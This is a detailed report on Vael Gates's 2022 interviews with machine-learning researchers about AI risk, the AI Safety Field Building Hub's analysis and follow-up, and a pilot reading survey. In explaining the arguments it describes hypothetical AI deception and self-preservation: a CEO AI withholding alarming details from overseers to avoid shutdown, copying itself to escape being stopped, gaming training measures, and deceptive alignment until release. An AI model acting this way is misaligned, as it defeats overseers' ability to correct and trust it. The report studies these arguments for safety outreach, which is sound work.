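# Vael Gates's outreach to machine-learning researchers and the AI Safety Field Building Hub, 2022–23

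## Who was interviewed, and how the conversations were held

In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, interviewed 97 artificial intelligence (AI) researchers about the future of their field and about arguments that very capable AI systems could be dangerous. That July Gates founded a small organisation, the AI Safety Field Building Hub (the Hub), which analysed and published the interviews and ran a paid pilot survey of introductory reading on AI safety. The Hub closed in February 2023. Arkose, a nonprofit Gates founded afterwards, continued the outreach and held calls with researchers until June 2025.

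Gates, who uses the pronoun they, came to this work from cognitive science. They finished a PhD in neuroscience at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2021, on computational models of how people collaborate. They also did research affiliated with Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic AI safety centre. According to Stanford HAI's profile *Vael Gates* (June 2021), they were planning an "ethnography of AI researchers" and had not yet settled its scope.

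On their personal site, Gates describes their work as field-building, which means enabling and enlarging the research, engineering and governance communities concerned with AI safety. A field-builder tries to attract people, money and standing to the field and leaves the safety research to others. Much of this effort is aimed at students, but Gates focused on working researchers and explained why in *Announcing the AI Safety Field Building Hub* (July 2022): safety research was short of people at PhD level and above, and such people are less willing than undergraduates to change careers unless jobs, prestige and professional norms already favor the change. Outreach therefore had to shift opinion across the whole AI research community as well as persuade a few recruits. Gates also thought that clumsy outreach could do more damage among researchers than among students.

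The interviews were both research and outreach. The abstract for Stanford HAI's *HAI Weekly Seminar with Vael Gates* (2022) presents them as research into how the people who build AI perceive its benefits and risks. The Hub's announcement lists the same 97 conversations as outreach. Gates was measuring opinions and trying to change them in the same hour, which matters for interpreting almost every number the project produced.

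### The two arguments

Each conversation centered on three questions, and Gates later posted the script for them. The script opened with artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a loose label for very general systems, perhaps able to replace all current human jobs, so that there could be a "CEO AI" or a "scientist AI". Gates described the field's progress in the ten years from AlexNet, an image-recognition network of 2012, to the language model GPT-3, and supposed that money, talent, better algorithms and better hardware would keep arriving. Existing methods might then scale up to AGI, or it might take a new paradigm. Gates asked whether AGI would ever happen by either route and, if so, when. In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* (2023), Gates concedes that the definition was imprecise, so two people who both answered "in 50 years" may have had different machines in mind.

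Gates then presented the argument that a highly intelligent system will not pursue exactly the goal its designers had in mind, and that this mismatch is dangerous. Gates asked the interviewee to imagine telling a CEO AI to maximise profit while trying not to exploit people, run out of money or cause side effects. Engineers find it hard to turn such wishes into a mathematical objective, and a system optimises the objective it is given, even if its designers left something out. Gates (2022) gave a real example in a Stanford talk that June. Designers trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. The boat circled one corner of the course, collecting bonuses, and never won a race.

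The instrumental-incentives argument extended the example of the CEO AI. Suppose people must approve its big plans based on a one-page memo, and some of its plans fail because people shut it down. Leaving alarming details out of the memo then makes its plans more likely to succeed. The AI has this incentive even if nobody programmed it to want to survive, because staying switched on is useful for nearly any goal. Gates used a line from the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Gates put to interviewees the claim that highly intelligent systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off or limited, and that this is dangerous.

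Together, the arguments are meant to cast doubt on trial and error, the usual engineering approach. If the goal is slightly wrong and the system has reason to resist correction, there may be only one chance to get the goal right.

These questions have a weakness as survey questions because each combines a prediction with a judgment ("and this is dangerous"), and a person can accept the prediction while doubting the judgment. When Gates put the instrumental-incentives question to the audience at the Stanford talk, one person typed that they agreed about the incentive but were unsure about the danger.

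### The order of events

- 2 February to 4 March 2022: Gates interviewed 86 researchers for an academic study. They held 11 further interviews outside it, one of them on 24 March.
- 9 May 2022: Gates published the 11 transcripts.
- 1 June 2022: Gates presented interim results at Stanford.
- 28 July 2022: Gates announced the Hub.
- 2 February 2023: Gates published a retrospective on the Hub, which was closing.

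The interviews ended about four months before the Hub existed. *Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub* (2023) also notes this alongside its figures on whether the conversations changed anyone's beliefs or work. Any such change resulted from Gates's earlier project; the Hub added analysis and publication.

### Finding people to talk to

Ninety-two of the interviewees came from the author lists of NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences. The project's page, *Interviews*, describes them as "randomly selected" from the 2021 submissions. Elsewhere, Gates describes them as authors of accepted papers, which is a narrower group. The other five were recommended. They were mostly senior people at particular organisations, whose views on safety Gates expected to be especially useful.

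Gates wrote to people cold, using the standard form of an academic request, which offers a set payment for a set amount of time spent on a survey about a given topic. Gates reproduced the opening of the message in a comment on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. It introduced Gates as a Stanford postdoctoral fellow studying productive and active AI researchers' perceptions of AI and the future of the field. It also gave two sample questions, which asked what the largest benefits and risks of AI are and what attitudes the reader would like colleagues to hold. It did not mention AI safety. Gates deliberately left out the risks of advanced AI to avoid attracting only people who already had opinions about them.

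Gates recalled, "off the top of my head", that the response rate among conference authors was usually below 5%. At 5%, 92 interviews would have taken 1,840 emails, so the actual number of emails was probably higher.

### On the call

The calls took place on Zoom and lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates began with the interviewee's area of AI, then asked what excited and worried them most about the technology and what the world might look like in at least 50 years. The AGI question came next, followed by the two arguments. Any remaining time went to topics such as policy, public opinion, whether the interviewee had heard of AI safety or AI alignment (the narrower problem of making systems do what people intend), and what would lead them to work on it.

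Gates did not ask everyone every question. Some conversations ran out of time before reaching instrumental incentives. Gates also added some questions partway through the series and dropped others. Only 22 people have a recorded answer about what motivates their work, because that question was dropped early. Gates was less likely to ask about working on alignment if a person had already rejected AGI or the arguments, so as not to frustrate them. Only 55 people have a recorded answer to that question, and they are probably more sympathetic than the interviewees as a whole, which would skew any percentage calculated from their answers. Nearly everyone answered the earlier core questions, with 96 of 97 people giving some response on AGI and 95 on the alignment argument.

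Gates also changed the wording over time, adding to the explanations to answer objections before interviewees raised them, so later participants heard a better-defended case than earlier ones. Gates argued with interviewees as well. When someone said that people could physically stop a dangerous machine, for example, Gates would reply that a system as clever as a human might foresee this and copy itself elsewhere.

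In one of the released transcripts, *Interview with cvgig, on 3/24/22* (2022), a computational neuroscientist (the letters stand in for a name) doubted that present methods would lead to AGI. The neuroscientist said that "the beginning of any form of saturating function is an exponential", so fast progress now could still be followed by a plateau, and put AGI more than 50 years away. Gates asked whether that meant a hundred years or a thousand, but the neuroscientist would not guess.

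The neuroscientist responded to the alignment argument with "I completely agree", but gave a rather different reason, that no society or company could ever settle on what the objective should be. Gates answered that matching a system to even one person's wishes might be hard, regardless of whose wishes should count. The neuroscientist's response can correctly be classed as "agrees", but the neuroscientist was partly agreeing with a different argument.

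The neuroscientist was less receptive to the memo story. They found it "pretty ridiculous" to give a CEO robot profit as its goal in the first place, though they thought simple objectives would produce many bad consequences in a large system. Evidence that the field was heading for existential risk within a few years would persuade them to work on the problem, but for now it was "something to get to eventually". Gates did not press them, saying, "am I working in technical AI safety? Nope."

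The neuroscientist reported no particular change of mind, said they had enjoyed the conversation, and added that they would have done it unpaid. They had remarked earlier, "I don't know what audience I'm supposed to be talking to", but did not ask what the interview was for until this point, 37 minutes in. Gates explained that they were part of the AI alignment community.

### From 11 public transcripts to 83

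The academic study's 86 interviews went through Stanford's ethics review for human-subjects research, and in spring 2022 Gates did not expect to release their transcripts. The other 11 interviews were a separate project outside the university, whose participants agreed in advance to anonymous publication. Six of the participants were conference authors and five were the recommended experts. Gates paid this group more than the participants in the academic study, and doubted that the experts would have talked without the money.

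Gates published these 11 in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022), with the approximate script, informal notes and the reading they sent to interviewees after the calls. The collection does not represent the average interviewee well, because the five experts make up nearly half of it but only about a twentieth of the full sample. Gates noted that these experts had thought about alignment "uncommonly much". Two of the 11, Michael Littman and David Duvenaud, later allowed Gates to publish their interviews under their names.

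The Hub later anonymised and released 72 more transcripts, one for every remaining researcher who gave permission. This brought the total to 83 of 97, so outsiders can check the analysis against most of the conversations. The other 14 transcripts remain private.

### Who they were, and whom they can stand for

Of the 97 interviewees, 87 were men, 8 were women and 2 were listed as "other". Fifty-seven worked in the United States, 9 in Canada, 7 in Britain and 4 in China, although only 27 had taken their first degree in the United States. The project estimated from graduation dates that the median age was about 30. Sixty-six people worked in academia, 21 in industry, 7 in both and 3 at research institutes.

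The term "established researchers" needs some qualification, because the largest group was PhD students. There were 38 of them, along with 10 assistant professors, 8 postdocs and 3 full professors. The median h-index was 8. (A researcher's h-index is the largest number h for which they have h papers with at least h citations each.) The median excludes one person, mainly from another field, whose h-index exceeded 200. Most of the interviewees were publishing at the top conferences, but relatively few could set a laboratory's direction or decide whom it hired.

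The recruitment method limits what can be concluded from the answers. Even when names are drawn at random from a conference list, if fewer than one person in twenty replies, those who reply can differ from the rest in ways that no statistical adjustment will correct. Gates thought they were "friendly, sociable people who wanted to talk about their work", or people who wanted to help or wanted the money, and that they had time. People like that may be more willing than their colleagues to accept a stranger's argument, and to say kind things about the conversation later.

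Because the email didn't mention the topic, neither enthusiasts for AI safety nor people who find it irritating could select themselves on that basis. It also meant that people arrived unprepared. Most had never thought much about the world 50 years ahead, and very few knew the two arguments in detail. Their answers are useful to someone planning outreach, who will mostly encounter first reactions, but are much weaker evidence of what machine-learning experts would conclude after studying the question.

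Russia invaded Ukraine while the academic study was under way, and some interviewees brought up the war when they compared AI with other dangers. A run of striking AI results in April and May 2022 came just too late to affect anybody's answers. These results included DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could play video games, caption images and control a robot arm.

### Gates's advice to other interviewers

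Gates hoped that others would continue the conversations, and published notes for them alongside the first transcripts. Gates's main worry was that young members of effective altruism, the movement that supplied much of AI safety's funding and personnel, sometimes treated researchers as "young, influenceable proto-EAs". An argument that persuades someone with the movement's values may not persuade someone without them. Older people with established careers also have more worked-out views of the world, and a new idea has to fit into those views to have a lasting effect. The interviewer therefore has to find out what each person thinks and respond to that, rather than deliver a prepared pitch.

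Gates compared the work to therapy, where the relationship affects how open a person is, separately from how good the arguments are. They suspected that interviewers need to be at least partly insiders, though a graduate student talking to faculty, or a researcher talking to a colleague, might qualify. They credited their own noticeably friendly manner, decent knowledge of AI and of the safety arguments, and status as a Stanford postdoc who had done AI work at Berkeley. Conscientiousness and some way of reaching researchers also help. Gates added that extroversion would have helped, but that they were not extroverted.

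Gates's advice had become more cautious by late 2022. Gates wrote in a forum comment that most people would not suit the role, because experienced researchers have status hierarchies and a culture that outsiders do not see at first, and warned people against starting such outreach on their own. Gates also seldom sent interviewees to LessWrong or the rationalist community around it unless they had already warmed to the subject in conversation. Field-builders disagreed about this at the time. Gates wanted room in alignment for people who would rather work in ordinary academia or industry, and thought that anyone drawn to the rationalists would easily find them through a search engine.

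All of this is one practitioner's judgement. Gates conducted the interviews and never compared one style with another, so readers can't tell from the transcripts how much the researchers were responding to the arguments and how much to Gates's manner. If Gates is right that manner matters so much, another interviewer with the same script could get noticeably different results. In the Hub's announcement, Gates wrote that they might be "uniquely suited" to these conversations, and proposed training less senior academics to test this.

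## What the researchers answered, and whether the conversations changed anything

Maheen Shermohammed analysed the interviews for the Hub and, with Gates's help, published a long quantitative report on them in early 2023. Zi Cheng (Sam) Huang tagged the transcripts of the 97 conversations so that similar answers could be counted. A person could receive several tags on one question, and some of these contradict each other because people hedged or changed their minds during the hour-long conversation.

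Shermohammed names Gates's selective questioning and the "somewhat haphazard" tagging as two large weaknesses in the data. Huang did most of the tagging, while Gates helped and made occasional corrections but did not check all of it. Neither worked blind. They could see everything else an interviewee had said when deciding whether an answer counted as agreement, and Gates had also taken part in the conversations. Even a simple label could be unreliable. The team recorded each researcher's subfield twice, once from the interview and once from Google Scholar and personal websites, and the two versions did not match closely.

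### When AGI would come

The answers date from February and March 2022, before ChatGPT existed. *Interviews* reports that 75% of the researchers (73 of 97) said at some point that AGI would arrive. Of those 73, 32% put it within 50 years, 40% between 50 and 200 years away, and 18% more than 200 years away, while 28% gave a very wide range. The shares total more than 100% because some people gave more than one answer.

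Another 21 people said only that AGI would never happen, most often because they could not see current progress leading to it. Nine more said "never" but also gave a date. The team checked four of these nine, and all four had said "never" first. Some people evidently revised their view while talking to Gates, though four is a small sample and Gates was offering counterarguments.

Most researchers (76%) had heard of AI safety in some form, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. People who already knew of either were somewhat more likely to accept the arguments. But 30 of the 55 people who accepted the alignment argument had never heard of alignment, so a few minutes of explanation was enough for them to accept it, at least provisionally.

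### How many agreed depends on how one counts

The summary describes participants as "pretty split" on both arguments. The split is hard to express as a percentage. For example, of the 95 people with a recorded response to the alignment argument, 55 called it valid at some point and 58 called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 did both.

For most comparisons Shermohammed counted anyone who ever said "valid" as agreeing, which gives 55 of 95, or 58%. A stricter count, which excludes anyone who ever called the argument invalid, gives at most 37, or 39%. Both figures are accurate, but the first suggests that most researchers accepted the argument and the second that most had objections. For the instrumental-incentives argument, agreement is 60% (55 of 91) by the generous count and at most 44% by the strict one.

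The generous rule works reasonably well for testing whether a researcher can be brought to see the point, but poorly for estimating settled opinion. Under this rule, a person who says "sure, that's valid" and then spends ten minutes explaining why it isn't a problem still counts as agreeing.

### What they objected to

These were the common reasons for rejecting the alignment argument:

- Engineers will solve such problems in the normal course of developing AI. (Shermohammed warns that this tag covers a very mixed set of answers.)
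- Humans are also misaligned with one another, and society copes, which limits how bad the problem can be.
- People will test systems and add safeguards before releasing them.
- Designers won't choose an objective that leads to dangerous behaviour.
- Alignment does not have to be perfect.

The researchers mostly answered the instrumental-incentives argument by saying that nobody would design a loss function (the quantity a system is trained to minimise) that produced such incentives, or that humans or other AI systems would provide oversight.

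Several of these objections assume that someone will notice a fault in time to correct it. Gates meant the story of the CEO AI and its one-page memo to challenge that assumption, since an overseer who sees only the memo cannot correct what it leaves out. The oversight objection is therefore a full answer only if it includes how the overseers would find out about such faults. The testing objection is stronger for systems whose failures are visible and do little harm, like the boat that circled for points, than for systems with a reason to behave well during tests.

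Others accepted that there might be a risk but worried more about other dangers. Seventeen were more worried about people misusing AI than about AI pursuing the wrong goal, and 11 thought other large-scale threats to humanity were worse. Someone could hold either view without finding a flaw in the arguments, and explaining alignment further would not necessarily change their mind.

The Hub turned this material into an interactive guide, which Lukas Trötzmüller wrote with Gates. It draws mostly on the interviews, but also on Trötzmüller's conversations with 22 effective altruists, chosen because they were sceptical about AI risk or the value of safety work. Readers see an argument and say whether they agree. If they don't, they choose from a list of objections, each leading to a short article with possible replies, and then say whether the reply is plausible. Trötzmüller thought some of the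 argumentation could be more rigorous, and he and Gates both worried that a reader who picked an objection and got a page of rebuttal might hold to it more firmly. In an interview Gates could respond to what a person meant, but the guide offers only a fixed list of objections and prepared replies.

### Who would work on it

Of the 97 researchers, 55 have a recorded answer on whether they would work on alignment research. Thirteen of them (24%) were potentially interested, and three already did such work. Gates chose whom to ask, so the interested share among all 97 would probably have been lower.

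Almost all of the 13 said they would need to learn more about the problem, and/or have a more specific research question or some incentive to work on it. People who were not interested said they had other priorities and skills, wanted to see examples of the problem in current systems, or were not at the forefront of the relevant research.

Accepting the alignment argument made little difference to whether researchers were interested in working on alignment. Among the 50 people with an answer to both questions, 68% of those who accepted the argument said no to working on alignment, as did 69% of those who rejected it. Expecting AGI mattered more. Nobody who thought it would never happen was interested, and among the others, interest was lower the later they expected it.

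Gates's suggested explanation, in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, is that people may have heard a practical question, roughly whether they were free to take on a project that was close to their existing research and resembled alignment as they understood it. If so, a "no" is better evidence about a person's job than about their opinion of the risk. Gates concluded that outreach should offer researchers concrete problems near their current work, since few people will overhaul a research programme because of a philosophical argument. The selective questioning weakens this inference, because those who rejected the arguments but were still asked were probably the friendlier ones.

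### The follow-up

On 29 July 2022, five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed the 86 participants in the academic study three yes-or-no questions: whether Gates could publish their anonymised transcript, whether the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and whether it had caused them to take any new actions in their work. Eighty-two people (95%) replied. Of these, 42 (51%) reported a lasting effect on their beliefs and 12 (15%) reported a new action.

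Gates did not send these questions to the 11 interviewees outside the study, who included all five recommended experts, so the follow-up covers only conference authors.

It is unclear how much weight to give the 51%. The respondents had volunteered to talk to a stranger, had mostly enjoyed it, and were replying to that same person under their own names. Gates also had no comparison group. AI advanced quickly that spring, and a researcher whose views shifted between March and July might credit a memorable conversation for a change that the news would have produced anyway. Gates could have repeated the original questions about AGI and the two arguments with both the interviewees and similar researchers who had not been interviewed, then compared how far each group's views moved. Asking people whether the conversation had affected them is much quicker, but it measures only their impression of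 the change.

The wording also leaves out the direction of the change. A researcher who came away newly worried about AI would answer yes, as would one who had worked out for the first time why the worry was mistaken. This matters because people who rejected the alignment argument in the interview reported lasting effects more often than people who accepted it. Shermohammed takes this to mean that even unconvinced participants found the discussion intellectually interesting. They may also have hardened their position, and a yes-or-no answer can't distinguish that from interest.

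The pattern may be noise. It reverses for the instrumental-incentives argument, and both patterns reverse when the outcome is a new action. "Everyone else" in this table includes a few people with no recorded view of the argument.

| View in the interview | Reported a lasting effect | Reported a new action |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the alignment argument | 21 of 47 (45%) | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Everyone else | 21 of 35 (60%) | 3 of 35 (9%) |
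| Accepted the instrumental-incentives argument | 25 of 46 (54%) | 5 of 46 (11%) |
| Everyone else | 17 of 36 (47%) | 7 of 36 (19%) |

The figure for new actions is smaller but probably more meaningful, since people are less likely to imagine that they did something than that they were influenced. Even so, Gates notes that it is hard to know what a "new action" was. It could be starting a project or mentioning the subject to a colleague. Those who answered no and added comments tended to write about projects or decisions, which suggests that they, at least, took "action" to mean something substantial.

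### Interest did not lead to action

Of the 13 people who had sounded interested in alignment research, 11 answered the follow-up, and all 11 said they had taken no new action. Twelve other people did report one. Seven of them were among the 28 people who had said no to alignment work and later replied, and the other five had no recorded answer about alignment work.

This result is only weak evidence against judging outreach by how keen people sound at the end of a call, because the numbers are tiny. If interest had nothing to do with action, and the 7 actions fell at random among these 39 people, the chance that all 7 would be among the 28 who had said no is about 0.08, by a one-sided exact test (this report's own calculation). Counting equally unlikely results in the other direction raises it to about 0.16. Nobody predicted this pattern in advance, and it stood out from a large set of comparisons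 because it was strange.

The safer conclusion is that expressed interest did not predict action in this group, and there is no good evidence that it predicted inaction either. Interested people may have done nothing because they had said they needed more reading, a specific problem or an incentive, and a single conversation supplies little of that.

### Could Gates have predicted who would be receptive?

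Gates wanted to know whether a field-builder could tell from a researcher's website or a few questions whether a conversation would be worthwhile. They spent more than 40 hours on the analysis, then gave up on tidying the full reasoning for publication and released the conclusions with a shortened appendix.

The strongest useful result came from asking people during the interview whether they had changed their mind about anything. Of the 58 people with a recorded answer, 24 said yes, 22 said no and 12 were ambiguous. (Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or immovable, so the 41% who said yes is too high for the whole group.) People who said yes were more likely to report a lasting effect months later, with a Spearman's rho of 0.49 among 50 people. Rho ranges from -1, when two rankings are exactly opposite, to 1, when they are identical, and 0.49 is substantial for survey data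 of this kind. Gates suggests using the question as a litmus test.

Comparing people's answers on the call with their answers to the follow-up is a rather circular test of persuasion, because the same person is judging the same conversation twice for the same interviewer. It does show that people were consistent, and that those who said on the call that they had changed their minds weren't just being polite in the moment. But of the 19 people who said they had not changed their minds and who answered the follow-up, 7 still reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, so a "lasting effect" can't always have meant a change of view.

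Information available before the call was less helpful. Researchers who accepted both arguments tended to have higher h-indices and to work at higher-ranked universities (rho -0.37 among 67 people, negative because the best university is ranked first). If this held up, it would mean that prominent researchers were more receptive than others, which would matter for outreach. Gates planned to contact more people in reinforcement learning and statistical inference, and fewer in computer vision and optimisation, but called the subfield results chaotic and said readers shouldn't trust them.

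That warning should also apply to the university result. Shermohammed compared 12 kinds of answer with about 30 background traits, which makes roughly 370 pairs, and did not correct for the number of comparisons. About 18 of those pairs would pass the usual threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.05) by chance. Seventeen passed when the analysis used the subfields people gave in the interview, and 26 passed when it used the subfields from their websites. The correlation with university rank has a p-value of 0.002, but it would not be significant after the simplest correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of comparisons. The correlation between changing one's mind and a lasting effect would still be significant, because it comes from a much smaller table of 36 pairs.

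*Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*, a study the Hub supported, used a 2022 survey of conference authors by the research group AI Impacts. In that survey, researchers with five years' experience or less were more sympathetic to alignment research, and people in industry were more worried than academics. Gates's interviews, however, showed no clear effect of age or sector.

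### How the answers compare with later surveys

The time ranges Gates's interviewees chose now look long, but much depends on how AGI is defined. In October 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,778 published researchers when unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date for full automation of every occupation was 2116. The two milestones sound almost equivalent, and Gates used "AGI" loosely enough to mean either. The 2047 date falls in Gates's shortest range, which only about a third of the interviewees who expected AGI had chosen, while the 2116 date falls in the range of 50 to 200 years.

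The closest comparison on the arguments themselves is *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 people with experience in machine learning, mostly academics. Field used a language model to extract the main objections from 42 of Gates's interviews, then turned them into statements for respondents to rate. About half (51%) agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, and 35% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly. Those figures are compatible with the divided response Gates got to the instrumental-incentives argument. Field also found that 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many people who doubt particular arguments still think the subject deserves attention.

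Familiarity with AI alignment seems to have grown. Only 41% of Gates's interviewees had heard of it, whereas about two-thirds of Field's respondents said they knew at least a little about the alignment problem. Some of that difference may come from recruitment, because about 9% of Field's sample were safety researchers and only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied.

Gates and Collin Burns ran a reading survey of 28 machine-learning researchers, separate from the interviews, and found that such researchers prefer technical material written for them. Field mistakenly attributes this finding to the interviews.

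Field's respondents who knew least about safety concepts were also the least concerned, and Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. Causation could also run the other way, since people who find the risk plausible may go on to read about it. Field's own experiment also gives some reason to doubt the suggestion. Respondents rated the statements, read one of four short passages assigned at random, and rated the statements again. Three passages warned about advanced technology, and the fourth, an ordinary news article about AI, was the baseline. Concern rose slightly, but not enough to establish that the passages had any effect, and only 87 people got past the reading.

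Field's study is better designed than Gates's follow-up because it measures opinions before and after and has something to compare them with. But it tests a much weaker treatment. An hour with an attentive interviewer may change opinions a good deal even if five minutes with a text changes nothing, and nobody has tested conversations like Gates's in the way Field tested the text.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that in the newest survey of AI researchers, more than half of those questioned favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. Gates rarely got as far as policy in the interviews, and only 28 of the 97 interviewees have a recorded view on it. The most common view, held by 11 of them, was that policymakers don't know enough about AI. Five wanted regulation that would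 not slow research down.

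## Which introductory readings researchers preferred

In the second half of 2022, Gates and the machine-learning researcher Collin Burns piloted a survey for the Hub that asked researchers to read about AI alignment. Gates found interviewing tiring, and a survey could reach far more people. Most of the interviewees had never heard of alignment, so the survey, like the interviews, would be both research and outreach.

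They picked authors at random from the 2021 papers of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three large machine-learning conferences, and paid participants for about five hours of reading and questions. Twenty-eight people finished. They may not be typical, despite the random selection, because each had agreed to give a stranger that much time.

*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022) reported ratings for eight pieces. Participants scored each from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral, on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

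### The eight pieces

Gates and Burns chose fairly short pieces, most of them aimed at machine-learning researchers, and expected that kind to do best.

Participants read the introduction and first three posts of *More is Different for AI*, a blog series by Jacob Steinhardt, who runs a machine-learning laboratory at Berkeley. Steinhardt argues that AI systems gain qualitatively new abilities as they grow, much as a pile of uranium does very little until it passes a critical size. He concludes that experience with present systems is an incomplete guide and recommends adding thought experiments. The last of the four posts describes one called deceptive alignment, in which a system in training can plan ahead and has a goal different from the one its trainers reward. If the system acted on its own goal, training would change it, so it does better by behaving as the trainers want until they release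 it. Steinhardt writes that he first found this "pretty crazy and implausible", and he still doubts that it will happen exactly as described.

The second piece was the Stanford talk in which Gates argued that advanced AI could kill everyone and then reported what the interviewees thought of the argument. Sam Bowman, a language-processing researcher at New York University, wrote an essay telling his colleagues that their field was advancing quickly and often by accident, and that it could produce systems that deceive people and seek power.

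*Frequent arguments about alignment* (Schulman, 2021) is a dialogue between a Skeptic and an Advocate, based on Schulman's conversations with machine-learning researchers outside safety. Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, mostly sides with the Advocate. The Skeptic suggests, for example, that alignment will get easier as models get smarter, because a smart model will already understand what people mean by truth or wellbeing. The Advocate replies that a model can have this knowledge without acting on it, and that smarter models will also be better at gaming whatever measure people train them on. Several of Gates's interviewees had raised an objection similar to the Skeptic's.

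Russell's *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) puts the alignment argument in nearly mathematical form. If a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. Russell compares this to King Midas getting exactly what he asked for.

The other three pieces were popular among effective altruists. Paul Christiano's 2019 talk surveyed directions in alignment research. Ajeya Cotra's essay explained how deep-learning models could become dangerously misaligned and why current techniques might not prevent it. Joe Carlsmith's talk made a longer, more philosophical argument that power-seeking AI systems could cause an existential catastrophe.

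### The ratings

The table shows each piece's rank on each question. A range such as 3–5 means Gates and Burns grouped those pieces together. They did not rank Christiano's piece for agreement.

| Reading | Order read | Liking | Agreement | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 2nd | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gates | 6th | 2 | 2–5 | 2 |
| Bowman | 1st, with Russell | 3–5 | 2–5 | 3 |
| Schulman | 7th | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
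| Russell | 1st, with Bowman | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
| Christiano | 5th | 6–7 | – | 4–7 |
| Cotra | 4th | 6–7 | 6–7 | 4–7 |
| Carlsmith | 3rd | 8 | 6–7 | 8 |

Across the three questions, Steinhardt ranked first, followed by Gates and Bowman, then Schulman and Russell, then Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith. Cotra ranked low because her essay got lower scores for liking and agreement, though participants found it about as informative as Schulman's dialogue.

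The gap between the top two readings is small. Steinhardt's mean score for liking was 5.7 and Gates's was 5.4, each with a standard error of 0.2. A commenter calculated that a gap at least this large would occur about 29% of the time if the two pieces were equally well liked. That test treats the scores as coming from two separate groups, but the same people rated both pieces, so a paired test would have suited the data better. Gates replied that they had not expected such a gap to be significant. They had looked into a fuller analysis, could not settle how to handle three ratings per person per reading, and published summary statistics and the anonymised data.

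Everyone read the pieces in the same order, and the three lowest-ranked were consecutive, in the middle. Carlsmith's piece came right after the favourite, and Cotra's, which came next, covered much the same danger, so contrast or repetition could have lowered their scores. Tiredness alone doesn't explain the low rankings, because ratings recovered for Gates's talk, which came later and had the longest time slot, 45 minutes. Shuffling the order for each participant would have dealt with any effect of order.

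### Why some pieces did better

In their written answers, participants repeatedly asked to hear from AI researchers and complained about philosophical approaches. They disliked an emphasis on existential risk or fear, and wanted realism and empirical evidence instead of speculation. Gates and Burns do not say how many people made each complaint. Such evidence was hard to provide in 2022. Bowman conceded in his essay that the worst behaviour he described would require systems to understand their own situation, which models did not yet do, and that this made the risk harder to study.

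Gates and Burns concluded that material that effective altruists admire may not work well for machine-learning researchers. They thought Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith had produced excellent introductions, but they now wanted more short technical primers, more published papers and more lists of problems that a researcher could start on right away. Gates reached much the same conclusion from the interviews.

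Gates and Burns say that participants preferred pieces aimed at a machine-learning audience, which tended to be technical and written by machine-learning researchers. This is plausible, but the pilot can't show which feature of the preferred pieces mattered. It compared only eight pieces, which also differed in length, format and subject, and almost any explanation has an exception. For example, Gates's piece came second although Gates wasn't a machine-learning researcher, while Christiano's came sixth although he had worked on machine learning at OpenAI.

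Participants could see who had written each piece, and one commenter suspected that this caused many of the complaints. Readers may call a stranger's idea speculative when they would have called it deep coming from someone they respect. The commenter proposed repeating the survey with the authors' names swapped. Gates agreed that a writer's standing in the field probably mattered a good deal, but doubted that they would have the money, time or access to enough researchers to run it.

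Gates's name also appeared throughout the survey, and participants rated the talk before Gates had paid them. Gates thought this made little difference, since people criticised the pieces freely and commented on the talk much as they did on the others. This is some evidence that participants weren't just being polite, but a participant can write frank comments and still round a score up, so Gates's second place is less secure than Steinhardt's first. Gates often recommended Bowman's essay first.

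### Liking a text and being persuaded by it

Several commenters objected that the survey measured the wrong thing, since a researcher can enjoy an essay, agree with all of it and learn something without becoming more concerned about AI. One pointed out that an article that didn't discuss AI risk could have won. Another guessed that a typical researcher would read Steinhardt and carry on as before, whereas someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that alignment was a real research field and why people worried about catastrophe. They suggested asking how much each piece had changed the reader's mind.

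Gates accepted that the pieces differed in content as well as presentation, and that the write-up had not emphasized this enough. They said they could think of other hypotheses about what researchers would do after reading each piece, but had no data. Gates also said the objection reflected a disagreement over whether researchers need to think in terms of existential risk to do useful alignment work. A gentle introduction may be enough if they don't, but otherwise it may draw people into work on milder problems that does little to prevent a catastrophe.

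Some commenters went further and suspected that researchers prefer safety arguments that leave out the danger. This fits Steinhardt, who makes no explicit claim about existential risk. It fits the next two readings in the ranking badly, because Gates talks openly about human extinction and Bowman makes the instrumental-incentives argument. Even Steinhardt ends with deceptive alignment, which is about as speculative as anything in the set, though presenting it alongside his own doubts may have helped.

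A different commenter thought the exercise assumed that the arguments were right and only the framing needed work. They took the written answers as a sign that many participants knew the basic case and did not accept it, and thought it would be more useful to find out why. Gates pointed to the interview results, which covered this. Another reply suggested that researchers and effective altruists have different goals, so AI research may still be a rational choice for a selfish person even if the risk is high. That could explain why someone would ignore a danger they believed in, but it doesn't address the reasons some interviewees gave for rejecting the argument.

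### Whether it is honest to choose arguments for their appeal

One commenter suggested starting with the least controversial version of the subject, so that researchers would begin to think about it on their own. Months later, they might be more open to the argument about catastrophe or even arrive at it themselves. The comment originally included a comparison with propaganda.

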